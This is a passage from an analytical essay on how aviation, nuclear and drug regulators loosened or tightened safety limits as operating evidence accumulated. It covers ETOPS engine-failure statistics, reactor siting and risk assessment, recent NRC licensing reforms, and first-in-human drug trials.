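The chance of a first engine failure grows with the route length times the shutdown rate (L × E), and the chance of a second during the diversion grows with the average distance from an airport times the same rate (D × E). The index is the product of the two. For a 5,500-mile route with an average distance of 800 nautical miles and a rate of 0.02, it is 5,500 × 800 × 0.0004, or 1,760. If the shutdown rate halves, the average distance can rise to 3,200 nautical miles without changing the index. The older method considered only the farthest point on the route, so it treated a flight that was briefly three hours from an airport the same as one that stayed that far away for most of the night.

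Based on such models, the FAA concluded that at a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, independent engine failures were too unlikely to need a time limit. European regulators used a sliding threshold, from 0.014 for three-hour diversions down to 0.01 for ten-hour ones. The FAA preferred a single figure to avoid reassessing the engines each time a manufacturer asked for a longer limit. Even at 0.01, the second engine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping during a ten-hour diversion, the same as during a two-hour diversion at 0.05.

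All these figures assume that the two engines fail independently, but the FAA says the biggest threat to long flights is an event that stops several engines. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all three engines because of the same maintenance mistake on each, and volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four on a Boeing 747. Planes can also run out of fuel, as an Air Canada 767 did in 1983 and an Air Transat A330 did in 2001, though both landed without power. A worn engine can also fail when the pilot increases its power to make up for the loss of the other engine.

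Even a small chance of one cause stopping both engines would outweigh the risk of two independent failures. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, one of the engines stops on about 1 in 2,500 ten-hour flights. If 1 shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 2.5 million flights, about 17 times the figure in the table. The two risks would be equal if only 1 shutdown in 17,000 had a shared cause. By the rule of three, showing that shared causes are rarer than that would take about 50,000 shutdowns with no double failure, or 2.5 billion engine-hours.

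The statistics that justified longer limits therefore provide little information about the largest part of the danger. The FAA addresses that part with rules based on past incidents. Airlines plan fuel conservatively, monitor the condition of each engine and avoid letting one person work on both engines at the same time. Manufacturers design engines to withstand heavy rain and hail.

### Approval before service: the Boeing 777

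Under the 1988 guidance, a new twin-engine airliner needed service experience before it could fly far from an airport. Boeing wanted the 777 to have 180-minute approval from its first day with passengers, so the FAA created another way to get approval, called early ETOPS. Applicants have to show that the new aircraft avoids the design faults of earlier ones and test it rigorously on the ground and in the air.

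The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets out the requirements in their later form. The manufacturer must:

- review the problems that caused shutdowns or diversions on its earlier aircraft, and show what it has changed to prevent them;
- test any technology or manufacturing method that is new to the company;
- run a complete engine installation on the ground, then take it apart and inspect it;
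- fly the longest flights and diversions for which it wants approval, including at least two diversions with the same engine at its maximum continuous thrust;
- report every significant problem during development to the FAA, with a proposed solution.

A manufacturer can also combine the two routes. If the fleet has run for 15,000 engine-hours, the manufacturer may skip the main programme of demonstration flights, but must still do the design work, the ground tests and a shorter flight test. The FAA thus accepts the design review and tests in place of at least 235,000 hours of service.

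Boeing's programme for the 777 had 1,000 flight cycles, 90 of which simulated service with United Airlines, the first customer. Crews shut engines down in flight and flew for three hours on one engine. Norris reported in Flight International in 1995 that Boeing and United expected the FAA's 180-minute approval about a week before passenger flights began. The FAA granted it before the aircraft entered service.

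The tests were far too short to measure the shutdown rate. If the cycles averaged four hours, the two engines ran for a combined total of about 8,000 hours. With no shutdowns, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 0.375 per 1,000 engine-hours, almost 19 times the 180-minute threshold. Engines with a shutdown rate five times the threshold would have had a 45% chance of completing the tests without a shutdown.

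The case for early approval depends instead on finding faults through testing. Engineers can put an aircraft through cold, damp, long diversions and high thrust far more often than airline crews would, then inspect the engines for damage that has not yet caused a failure. In Bishop and colleagues' terms, such testing raises prior confidence, though how much a particular test programme should raise it is a matter of judgment.

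Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, through which national regulators worked together, disagreed with the FAA on how much the tests should count. According to Norris, they had said they would allow no more than 120 minutes when the 777 entered service. They also wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before allowing the version with General Electric engines 180 minutes. They gave the tests some credit, since 50,000 hours is only a fifth of the usual minimum, but they still wanted to see the engines in ordinary use.

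Fifty thousand hours would not have settled the matter statistically either. An engine at the 0.02 threshold would have about one shutdown in that time. Even with no shutdowns, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.06, close to the standard for 120 minutes, and it would take 150,000 hours without a shutdown to bring the bound down to 0.02. The European condition could still reveal a gross mistake that the tests had missed, such as a fault that appears only after months of ordinary maintenance.

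The difference narrowed within three years, by which time the 777 had a service record. According to Boeing (1998), the FAA approved the longer 777-300 for extended flights when it certified the aircraft in May 1998, and European regulators were due to approve a 180-minute limit later that month.

### The reversal of April 2018

The FAA had approved the Boeing 787, also a twin, to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport. In April 2018, it cut this to 140 minutes for 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines, which powered about a quarter of the 787 fleet, according to AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). According to the FAA (2018), about 262 aircraft were affected worldwide, 14 of them on the American register.

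The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) reports that several of these engines had failed over the previous year because of broken blades and seals, and that inspectors had found cracked blades in many others. Rolls-Royce then discovered that one row of compressor blades could vibrate at its natural frequency when the engine ran at high thrust at certain temperatures and altitudes. Repeated vibration gradually weakened the blades until one could break and stop the engine.

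This was especially dangerous in a diversion. When one engine stops, the pilot normally raises the other to its maximum continuous thrust and may keep it there for hours, the condition that damages the blades. Any existing cracks made failure even more likely. The formula for losing both engines uses the second engine's failure rate in normal flight, but here the loss of the first engine would raise that rate.

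A shorter limit reduces this danger but may not remove it. Cutting the diversion from 330 to 140 minutes divides the time at risk by about 2.4. If the remaining engine failed more than 2.4 times as often at high thrust as the calculation assumed, a 140-minute diversion would be riskier than the original estimate for 330 minutes. So the FAA also limited the thrust a diversion would require, by setting a maximum weight for each engine version at the start of the remote part of the flight. The maximum was lower in warm air. On one version of the 787-9, it fell from 530,400 pounds in standard or colder conditions to 451,100 pounds at 25°C above standard, and the FAA banned flights into any warmer air. It banned extended flights altogether with three versions of the engine.

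The directive took effect on the day of publication, without the usual public comment, and airlines had three days to change their flight manuals. The FAA called it an interim measure while Rolls-Royce developed a modification. Later that month, the FAA (2018) revised the limits after Boeing updated its figures. According to the FAA, European regulators allowed engines with new or refurbished blades to continue unrestricted until they had flown 300 cycles. This exemption fits the explanation that the damage built up with use. If so, a few long diversions with a new engine could miss such a fault.

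The FAA acted on the engine failures, the cracked blades and an engineering explanation of how they could lead to a double failure. It did not cite any case in which both engines had failed, or a breach of the fleet's shutdown limit. A regulator who waited for the statistics would have learned almost nothing about the real hazard, because aircraft rarely have to fly for hours on one engine.

### Why the shutdown record could justify longer limits

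Extended flights by twins grew from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over roughly the same period, the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA had once regarded 0.02 as the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 engines were at 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits the improvement largely to manufacturers and airlines, who corrected faults to keep their fleets under the limits. This explanation is plausible, but the effect of those corrections is hard to separate from general progress in engine design because the FAA has no comparison group of similar twins that stayed under the 60-minute rule.

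Regulators could use evidence to relax the limit for three reasons. First, engines shut down often enough for the rate to be measured, and nearly every shutdown ends in a safe landing, so regulators could collect data on failures without waiting for crashes. Second, the shutdown rate can be used to estimate both how often one engine fails and how often the other then fails too, provided that the engines fail independently. NASA also had near misses on the Shuttle, but could not say how often a damaged seal would lead to disaster. Third, the record came from the whole world's fleet, including flights close to airports, so regulators did not need to expose passengers to long diversions to get it.

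Third, regulators could tighten the limit again. If a fleet's shutdown rate rises above its threshold, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw approval. The pilots' union ALPA asked what would happen above the threshold. The FAA kept its discretion and dropped a proposed clause describing its response, because it already had the power to act. A fixed rule would have been more predictable, but it might not have been triggered in 2018. The FAA could act then because manufacturers and inspectors were reporting the causes of failures as well as the number.

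The worst case was also known, so Weitzman's argument about unlimited losses does not apply. The remaining reason for pessimism is that both engines could fail from a shared cause nobody has thought of, which 250,000 engine-hours would probably not reveal.

### Older engines or new aircraft

The 60-minute limit on twins came from a record of failures, so this history is not an example of a strict limit on a new hazard that relaxed as experience accumulated. According to the FAA, the old rules reflected the engines in use when regulators wrote them, and regulators kept the limit on twins in 1964 because the engines were not reliable enough. The limit then stayed in place for much more reliable jets.

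The delay is closer to Huber and Wildavsky's complaint that rules written for an older technology hold back a better one. The FAA writes that a new generation of very reliable twins in the 1980s undermined the premise of the rule. Airlines had to ask for exceptions one region or one aircraft at a time, and the rules for flying twins more than 60 minutes from an airport remained a set of special permissions until 2007.

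The 250,000 engine-hours and the year at 120 minutes are the requirements that do address novelty. A new combination or airline has to meet them or offer a substitute, however good its design looks. They are provisional limits in the sense used in earlier sections. They are modest compared with what worst-case statistics would demand, and the rules specify in advance what evidence will end them, which Congress never did for commercial spaceflight.

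Unlike twins, aircraft with three or four engines flew long routes with few special rules, because the extra engines made a loss of thrust less likely. When the FAA proposed to extend some of the requirements to them, many operators and manufacturers replied that 35 years of safe flying had shown such rules to be unnecessary. The FAA answered that this record came from easier conditions, since more flights now crossed the poles and the American military had abandoned diversion airfields in the Pacific and the Aleutian Islands.

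Extra engines also do not help with a cargo fire or a loss of cabin pressure. Boeing counted 73 losses of cabin pressure in cruise on its aircraft between 1980 and 2000, and 33 of them were on aircraft with more than two engines. An aircraft that loses pressure has to descend to about 10,000 feet, where it burns more fuel. Boeing calculated that if this happened between about 7.25 and 12.5 hours into a 16-hour flight, a modern four-engine airliner with normal reserves could not reach either end of the route. Twins already had to carry enough fuel for such an emergency. In 2007, the FAA extended this requirement to passenger aircraft with more than two engines on long routes. It also applied many of its other ETOPS rules to them when they flew more than 180 minutes from an airport, but exempted them from the special engine maintenance because their extra engines already gave enough protection.

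## Nuclear licensing and the growth of reactor experience

Core damage, in which cooling fails and the fuel overheats or melts, is the event that matters most at a nuclear power station. It is much rarer than an engine shutdown and has not happened at an American power reactor since 1979, so regulators have had little direct evidence of how often to expect it. They have still loosened many limits since the 1950s, relying first on strong buildings around reactors and later on calculated accident rates. They tightened others after accidents.

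### Distance from towns and credit for containment

In 1950, advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, proposed a rule for how far people should live from a reactor:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles of an area with no residents, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The formula gives a radius of about 12 miles for a reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat and about 17 miles for one producing 3,000 megawatts, a common size today. It did not account for a building that could hold back radioactive material.

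Engineers then began to put reactors inside gas-tight containment buildings, which allowed the empty zone around them to be much smaller. A draft Atomic Energy Commission table set its radius at 0.7 miles for a 1,500-megawatt reactor, about a seventeenth of the former radius. People could live beyond that, but the population within 13.3 miles had to be small enough to evacuate, and the nearest city had to be at least 17.7 miles away.

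The AEC had little operating experience to guide such decisions. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) describes how its staff judged each application separately because nobody could yet write standards for every kind of reactor. In 1956, a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in Fermi 1 and some of its fuel melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

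In a 1960 letter, *Reactor Site Criteria*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted novel reactors placed at isolated sites, with the degree of isolation depending on how much experience existed. It also refused to accept the level of harm common in other industries, because nobody knew the probability of a reactor accident well enough to make the comparison and nuclear power did not yet meet an economic need that would justify ordinary risks. It added that limits set while the industry was developing need not last into its maturity. This position amounts to tolerating less risk from a young industry, as well as estimating its risk to be higher.

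The committee opposed putting numbers into regulations because they would suggest more certainty than the data supported and discourage new ideas. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) still included some in its *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), which it issued as an interim guide because there was not enough experience to write detailed standards. Safeguards for novel designs had to reflect "the lack of certainty that only experience can provide", but a developer could supply them through either isolation or engineering.

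DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, set out the method behind the distances. They assumed that a water-cooled reactor's core melts and half of its iodine enters the containment building, where half of that sticks to surfaces. The building then leaks 0.1% of its contents a day. The share of the core's iodine that escapes in the first two hours is

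0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 2/24 ≈ 1 part in 48,000

The boundary of the empty zone had to be far enough from the reactor that someone standing there for those two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The whole-body limit was the emergency dose that radiation workers could receive once in a lifetime.

The short distance in the calculation depended heavily on the building, because far more iodine could escape if containment failed. The AEC required the extra distance from cities partly because it could imagine accidents worse than the one it used for the calculation. DiNunno and colleagues reported wide agreement that such accidents were extremely improbable, but did not estimate their probability.

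In comments collected by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), Oak Ridge National Laboratory warned that overly restrictive criteria could remove the incentive to develop safer reactors. The AEC expected experience from licensed plants to provide a better basis for weighing isolation against engineered safeguards, but it did not say how much experience would be enough. Regulators applied the interim guide to new power reactors until January 1997.

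### Extra limits on a prototype

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* (eCFR, 2026) contains its present rule for reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled types licensed before 1997, or that rely on new safety methods, such as cooling by natural circulation without pumps. The designer can use analysis, tests, experience or a combination to show that each safety feature works, and must have enough data to check the computer models over a range of normal and accident conditions.

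Alternatively, the designer can test a prototype plant. The NRC may then impose additional provisional requirements on the plant's site, safety features or operation to protect the public and staff during the tests. The rule does not require a prototype, however. Westinghouse obtained certification for its AP600, which cools itself without pumps in an accident, based on analysis and experiments in scaled-down test rigs.

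The tests have to include an equilibrium core, the mix of fresh and partly used fuel that a reactor settles into after repeated refuelling. A brief test of the first fuel load is not enough because a new reactor may behave differently after years of operation.

### The first calculated accident rate

In 1975, the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It estimated how often the core of an American power reactor would melt, a quantity closely related to what engineers now call core damage frequency. The method breaks an accident into steps. Analysts list events that could start one, such as a pipe break or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each occurs. They multiply each frequency by the probability that the plant's defences then fail, and add up the results:

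core damage frequency = Σ (frequency of starting event × probability that the defences fail)

Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails on one demand in 50, and engineers have a 90% chance of restoring power in time if both fail. If the failures are independent, this route leads to core damage about once in 750,000 years. If one generator failure in 20 has a cause that also disables the other, the frequency rises to about once in 210,000 years.

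Much of this calculation can rest on operating data, since pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to count. Analysts have much less evidence about how failures combine, how operators will respond, and which starting events they have left out. Aviation regulators similarly had little evidence about causes that could stop both engines.

Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years, and gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for accident probabilities. The record of core melts could not have supported so narrow a range, because American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years. By the rule of three, 300 reactor-years without a core melt would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 100 reactor-years.

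The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, a cooling pump failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. The accident did not involve a large pipe break, which regulators had treated as the worst credible accident. Rasmussen's team had recognised that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than large breaks did.

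The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. They noticed the open valve in time, and the reactor was at low power. The warning from this incident did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

The NRC paused new operating licences and then required many changes, including better operator training, clearer instruments and emergency plans for the ten miles around each plant. Most of the changes concerned the people running the plants, whose mistakes the older rules had largely neglected.

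The accident also gave regulators a reason to loosen one assumption. The AEC had assumed that half the core's iodine would enter the containment air as a gas, but much of it evidently stayed in the water during the accident. The containment building held, and only about 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, although millions of curies of noble gases did. Thousands of accident-free reactor-years could not have provided this evidence. The NRC later allowed plants to use more realistic assumptions about iodine.

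### Safety goals and small increases in risk

In 1986, the NRC adopted two numerical goals for the risk to people living near a plant. Reactor accidents should not raise the average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, or of dying of cancer, by more than 0.1%. The first goal works out to about one death a year per 2 million people. The NRC later adopted a simpler benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

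The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, turned calculated risks into a way of relaxing requirements. A plant's owner may propose a change to its licence even if the change would raise the calculated risk slightly. The main limits are:

| Calculated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the proposal |
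|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Normally considers it |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below about 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally allow it |

The limits are ten times lower for accidents that would release a large amount of radioactivity before people could evacuate. The plant must also keep several layers of defence and adequate safety margins, and monitor the effect of the change. The comparison with the limits uses the average of the possible risks, not an upper bound, much as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended.

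Under this approach, the NRC relaxed how often plants had to test the containment building for leaks. Plants had been required to pressurise the whole building about three times in ten years and measure how fast it leaked, and to test individual valves and seals more often. In 1995, the NRC allowed plants with good results to do the whole-building test once in ten years. It began granting individual extensions to 15 years in 2001, and in 2008 accepted a general method for justifying them.

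That method starts from 217 past tests, none of which had found a large leak. Analysts at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, applied the Jeffreys prior, which treats this record as half a failure in 218 tests, and put the chance of a large leak at 0.23%. They then assumed that a leak would on average go unnoticed for half the interval between tests. Moving from three tests in ten years to one in 15 therefore raises the chance that a leak is present about fivefold. For a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 50,000, the calculated increase in large early releases is

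(1/50,000) × 0.0023 × (5 − 1) ≈ 1.8 in 10 million per year

This is within the one-in-a-million limit that applies when the plant's total risk of such releases is low enough. But after 217 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a leak is about 1.4%. With that figure, the increase would be 1.1 in a million, just over the limit. The approval therefore depends on using the average instead of the upper bound.

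The evidence is better than for most reactor hazards because engineers can test a containment building without an accident. Local tests also find most leaks. However, the relaxation slows learning, because a fleet of 100 reactors that once had 30 whole-building tests a year would have fewer than seven.

Such calculations can fail, as one did at Davis-Besse. In 2001, the NRC asked the owners of Davis-Besse and similar reactors to inspect for cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel, and its staff wanted the most susceptible plants to do so by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner argued for a later date, and the NRC, relying partly on a risk estimate, agreed to February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel liner to hold the pressure. The estimate had covered cracked nozzles but not a cavity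 of that size. GAO later criticised the estimate and how the NRC had used it.

### Fukushima and the limits of the plant's defences

In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then disabled 12 of its 13 emergency diesel generators. Three reactors melted down, and their containments failed to hold in the radioactive material. A calculation that treated the generators as nearly independent would have underestimated the chance of losing so many at once, because one wave could reach almost all of them.

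A year later, the NRC ordered American plants to take measures that do not depend on predicting which disaster will occur. Plants had to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel after a loss of all normal power. The NRC also required better instruments for spent-fuel pools, and reliable vents on reactors with containments like those at Fukushima.

Regulators did not tighten every requirement. NRC staff had also studied filters that would trap radioactive material when operators vented the containment. The commissioners ended that work in 2015, after analysis showed that the risk to neighbours was well below the safety goals. In 2019, they voted 3 to 2 that a new rule would not require plants to protect the emergency equipment against floods and earthquakes worse than those the plants had been designed for. The accident made regulators reconsider rare combinations of failures,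 but the calculated rates still influenced how much protection they required.

### Counting core-damage accidents

The simplest test of the calculated rates is to compare them with the observed number of accidents per reactor-year. By 2026, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about a quarter of them in the United States. The table shows how much the observed rate depends on what an analyst counts. The bands are 90% credible intervals based on the Jeffreys prior.

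| Accidents counted | Number | Average rate per reactor-year | Uncertainty band |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Three Mile Island | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 1,300 |
| World: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 2,800 |
| World, counting each of the three Fukushima reactors | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 8,700 to 1 in 2,000 |
| The same, plus Fermi 1, Lucens in Switzerland, and two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France | 9 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,300 |

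The American record is compatible with Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, which gave about a 22% chance of at least one in 5,000 reactor-years, but also with a rate 15 times as high. The worldwide rates are all above his estimate, but he based it on two American water-cooled designs. Defenders of Western reactors exclude Chernobyl, a Soviet design without a full containment building, and several of the earlier accidents involved small or experimental reactors. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately makes the uncertainty band too narrow, because one tsunami struck them all.

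It is reasonable to exclude a reactor if its design differs from those being assessed in a way that caused the accident. But an analyst who excludes each accident after learning its cause will always end up with a clean record. Exclusions also have to apply to reactor-years, so an analyst who leaves out Chernobyl should leave out the years that other Soviet reactors of that type ran safely.

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How Safe Is Nuclear Power?*, estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years, or four in about 14,800. They found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents, depending on which of two databases they used. They had to use lists compiled by a newspaper and by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency did not publish one. With so few accidents, however, failing to detect learning is weak evidence that there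 was none.

Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi Core Meltdown Changed the Probability of Nuclear Accidents?*, objected to treating all years alike, since safety changes over time and accidents in one period affect the next. Their model gives recent years more weight. Under it, Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a meltdown in the following year about tenfold, whereas a simple count of major accidents would have risen only from two to three. The model's estimate rose so sharply partly because 25 years without a major accident had lowered it before 2011. Both increases reflect a change in what analysts had reason to believe about the world's other reactors, and don't imply that those reactors became more dangerous when the tsunami struck.

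Precursors, incidents that could have led to core damage, provide more data than accidents alone. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reviewed American incident reports from 1969 to 1979 for the NRC and estimated the chance that each serious incident would have damaged the core. Together, these estimates implied one core-damage accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years, a rate far above Rasmussen's. Three Mile Island accounted for a large part of this rate, and industry analysts argued that the study understated operators' chances of recovering from the other incidents.

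American power reactors have since run for about 4,500 reactor-years without core damage, which puts the 95% upper bound on the core damage rate at roughly 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. Showing that the rate was below the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 300 years for a fleet of 100. The largest increase that Regulatory Guide 1.174 normally permits, applied to every reactor in such a fleet, would add one accident in 1,000 years. That increase would be too small to detect in the operating record, so the NRC has to judge it from component data and models.

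### How large the accidents are

A core-damage rate counts Three Mile Island and Chernobyl equally. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) instead studied the cost of 175 nuclear accidents and incidents, including many that did not damage a core. They found that events costing more than $20 million had become less frequent since the 1970s, and estimated a current rate of about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. This contrasts with Rose and Sweeting's result on learning, but the two studies counted different events. The industry could have become better at avoiding ordinary accidents but not meltdowns.

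The sizes had changed too. After Three Mile Island, the median cost fell to less than a third of its earlier value, but the largest losses became far more extreme. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Wheatley and colleagues described the later costs with a fat-tailed distribution in which the chance of a cost above x falls as

P(cost > x) ∝ x^(−α), with α between 0.5 and 0.6

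With α = 0.55, an accident 1,000 times as costly is only about 45 times as rare. Because α is below 1, the average cost is finite only if losses have a ceiling, the same condition as in Weitzman's model. A reactor contains a finite amount of radioactive material, so a ceiling must exist, but raising that ceiling tenfold multiplies the average cost by about 2.8.

One study estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, without allowing for safety improvements made since 2011. The estimate rests on very few extreme events. Costs also depend on government decisions, such as whom to evacuate and for how long, so they are an imperfect measure of how dangerous the reactors were.

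The NRC's safety goals measure deaths among people living near a plant, so they capture little of the harm from displacement. The Fukushima accident forced more than 150,000 people to leave their homes but caused no early deaths from radiation among the public. A plant could therefore meet both goals and still have a significant chance of an accident that empties towns for years. Longer experience with small failures would not settle how much weight to give that possibility.

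### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations completely and speed up licensing. The order called for "data-backed" thresholds for deciding which accidents are credible, longer licence renewals where the data supported them, and a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War had already tested.

The proposals in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* differ in how much operating data supports them. One would extend renewed licences for existing plants. Regulators can assess this using thousands of reactor-years of operation and inspections of ageing parts, although the oldest American reactors still running have operated only since 1969. Another would allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment showed that the benefits to society justified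 the risks. A third would let owners use calculated risks to show that a change to a plant is too small to need the NRC's approval. The evidence for the last two would come mainly from models. The NRC estimates that all the proposals together would save $1.86 billion.

The proposal also restores the 1962 siting criteria for power reactors that qualify for the less demanding of two tiers. The AEC had expected experience to show how far engineering could replace distance from populated areas. Water-cooled plants have provided some of that evidence, particularly through the Three Mile Island accident, but the small reactors that would benefit use different designs and have almost no operating record.

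Part 53, the main new licensing framework, took effect on 29 April 2026. It is optional and open to any kind of commercial reactor, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that calculated risk is central to Part 53, whereas under the older rules it mostly supplements fixed requirements. Applicants must cover the risks of novel fuels and coolants, for which component records are thinnest. If an applicant claims a rate of one core-damage accident in 10 million reactor-years, but there is a 1% chance that the true rate is 1 in 1,000, Bishop and colleagues' weighted average gives an expected rate of about 1 in 100,000.

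The rule creating a faster route for tested designs became final in autumn 2026. The NRC now lets applicants cite an earlier authorisation by either department as evidence that a design's safety features work. Applicants must explain how that evidence meets the NRC's requirements and account for any differences in the design, site or hazards. The rule does not specify how long a reactor must have run.

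So far the tests have been short. According to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), seven new small American reactor designs reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in 2026, but these were physics tests, and none of the reactors had yet produced sustained power. Antares Nuclear had already dismantled its first reactor to make way for the next. Radiant planned to run its reactor for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Even if ten designs each ran that long, they would accumulate only about 1.6 reactor-years, too few to rule out a rate of one core-damage accident per reactor-year.

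Such tests can still be valuable because they let engineers check the physics and the computer models directly. Their value for licensing depends on how much of the required range they cover. A brief run at low power covers little of that range, which includes accident conditions and fuel that has been in use for a long time.

Opponents of the new route worried that it would bypass independent review, and that the departments accept different levels of risk and have different containment requirements. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and had not changed its safety standards. But independent review needs people who can recognise what a demonstration did not test, and NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell had told Congress in May that the agency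 was losing its most experienced staff.

The NRC is also narrowing the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Under a rule due to take effect in February 2027 unless it draws significant objections, the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). This keeps its attention on new designs, which have the shortest operating history. The committee will no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, and it will lose its formal power to recommend new rules and receive an answer within 90 days.

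## Drug approval and evidence gathered after launch

Regulators can learn about drugs much faster than about reactors, because a dangerous drug usually harms one person at a time and thousands of people may take it within months of its launch. They loosen limits on drugs in two ways. They can approve a drug early, on less evidence than usual, if the company agrees to supply more later. They can also lift a precaution, such as a compulsory blood test, after years of use. Early approval increases the uncertainty patients face, whereas the case for lifting a precaution depends on evidence already gathered, though people often discuss both as "flexibility".

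### From the first dose to a large trial

Companies test a new drug on people in stages. In phase 1, researchers give it to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, starting with a small dose and raising it in steps. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs of benefit and choose a dose. In phase 3, they usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.

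In March 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave TGN1412, an antibody meant to regulate the immune system, to people for the first time. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo, with about ten minutes between infusions, so most or all had already been dosed when the first fell ill. All six men given the drug suffered a massive release of immune signalling proteins, and several of their organs failed. They survived, though one lost toes and fingertips. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had done monkeys no visible harm, but human immune cells react much more strongly to the antibody than monkey cells do.

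A British expert group, and then the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in a 2007 guideline, advised researchers to dose one person first and wait long enough to see a reaction before dosing the next. They also advised basing the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, not only on what animals had tolerated. Staggering the doses takes about a day and would have spared five of the six men. It protects against drugs that quickly harm almost everyone, and in Bishop and colleagues' calculations the first few uses rule out this kind of fault. If a reaction affects only one person in ten, the first volunteer has a 90% chance of not having it.

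Detecting rarer side effects requires testing a drug on more people. Under a 1994 international guideline, a drug for long-term use against a non-life-threatening disease should be given to about 1,500 people in all, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and at least 100 for a year. The rule of three gives the rarest side effect that has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in each group.

| Length of treatment before approval | People | Rarest side effect likely to appear |
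|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year | 100 | about 1 in 33 |

A side effect that occurs in 1 user in 10,000 has only a 14% chance of appearing among 1,500 people, but it would harm about 100 of the drug's first million users. Researchers would need to study 30,000 people to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case.

Even when a drug causes harm during a trial, researchers may not be able to distinguish that harm from chance. Suppose a drug doubles the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. A one-year trial with 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo would produce about 15 heart attacks in the drug group and 7.5 in the placebo group. The usual statistical test would fail to detect the increased risk about two times in three, because chance alone often produces gaps nearly as large.

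### Approval first, proof of benefit later

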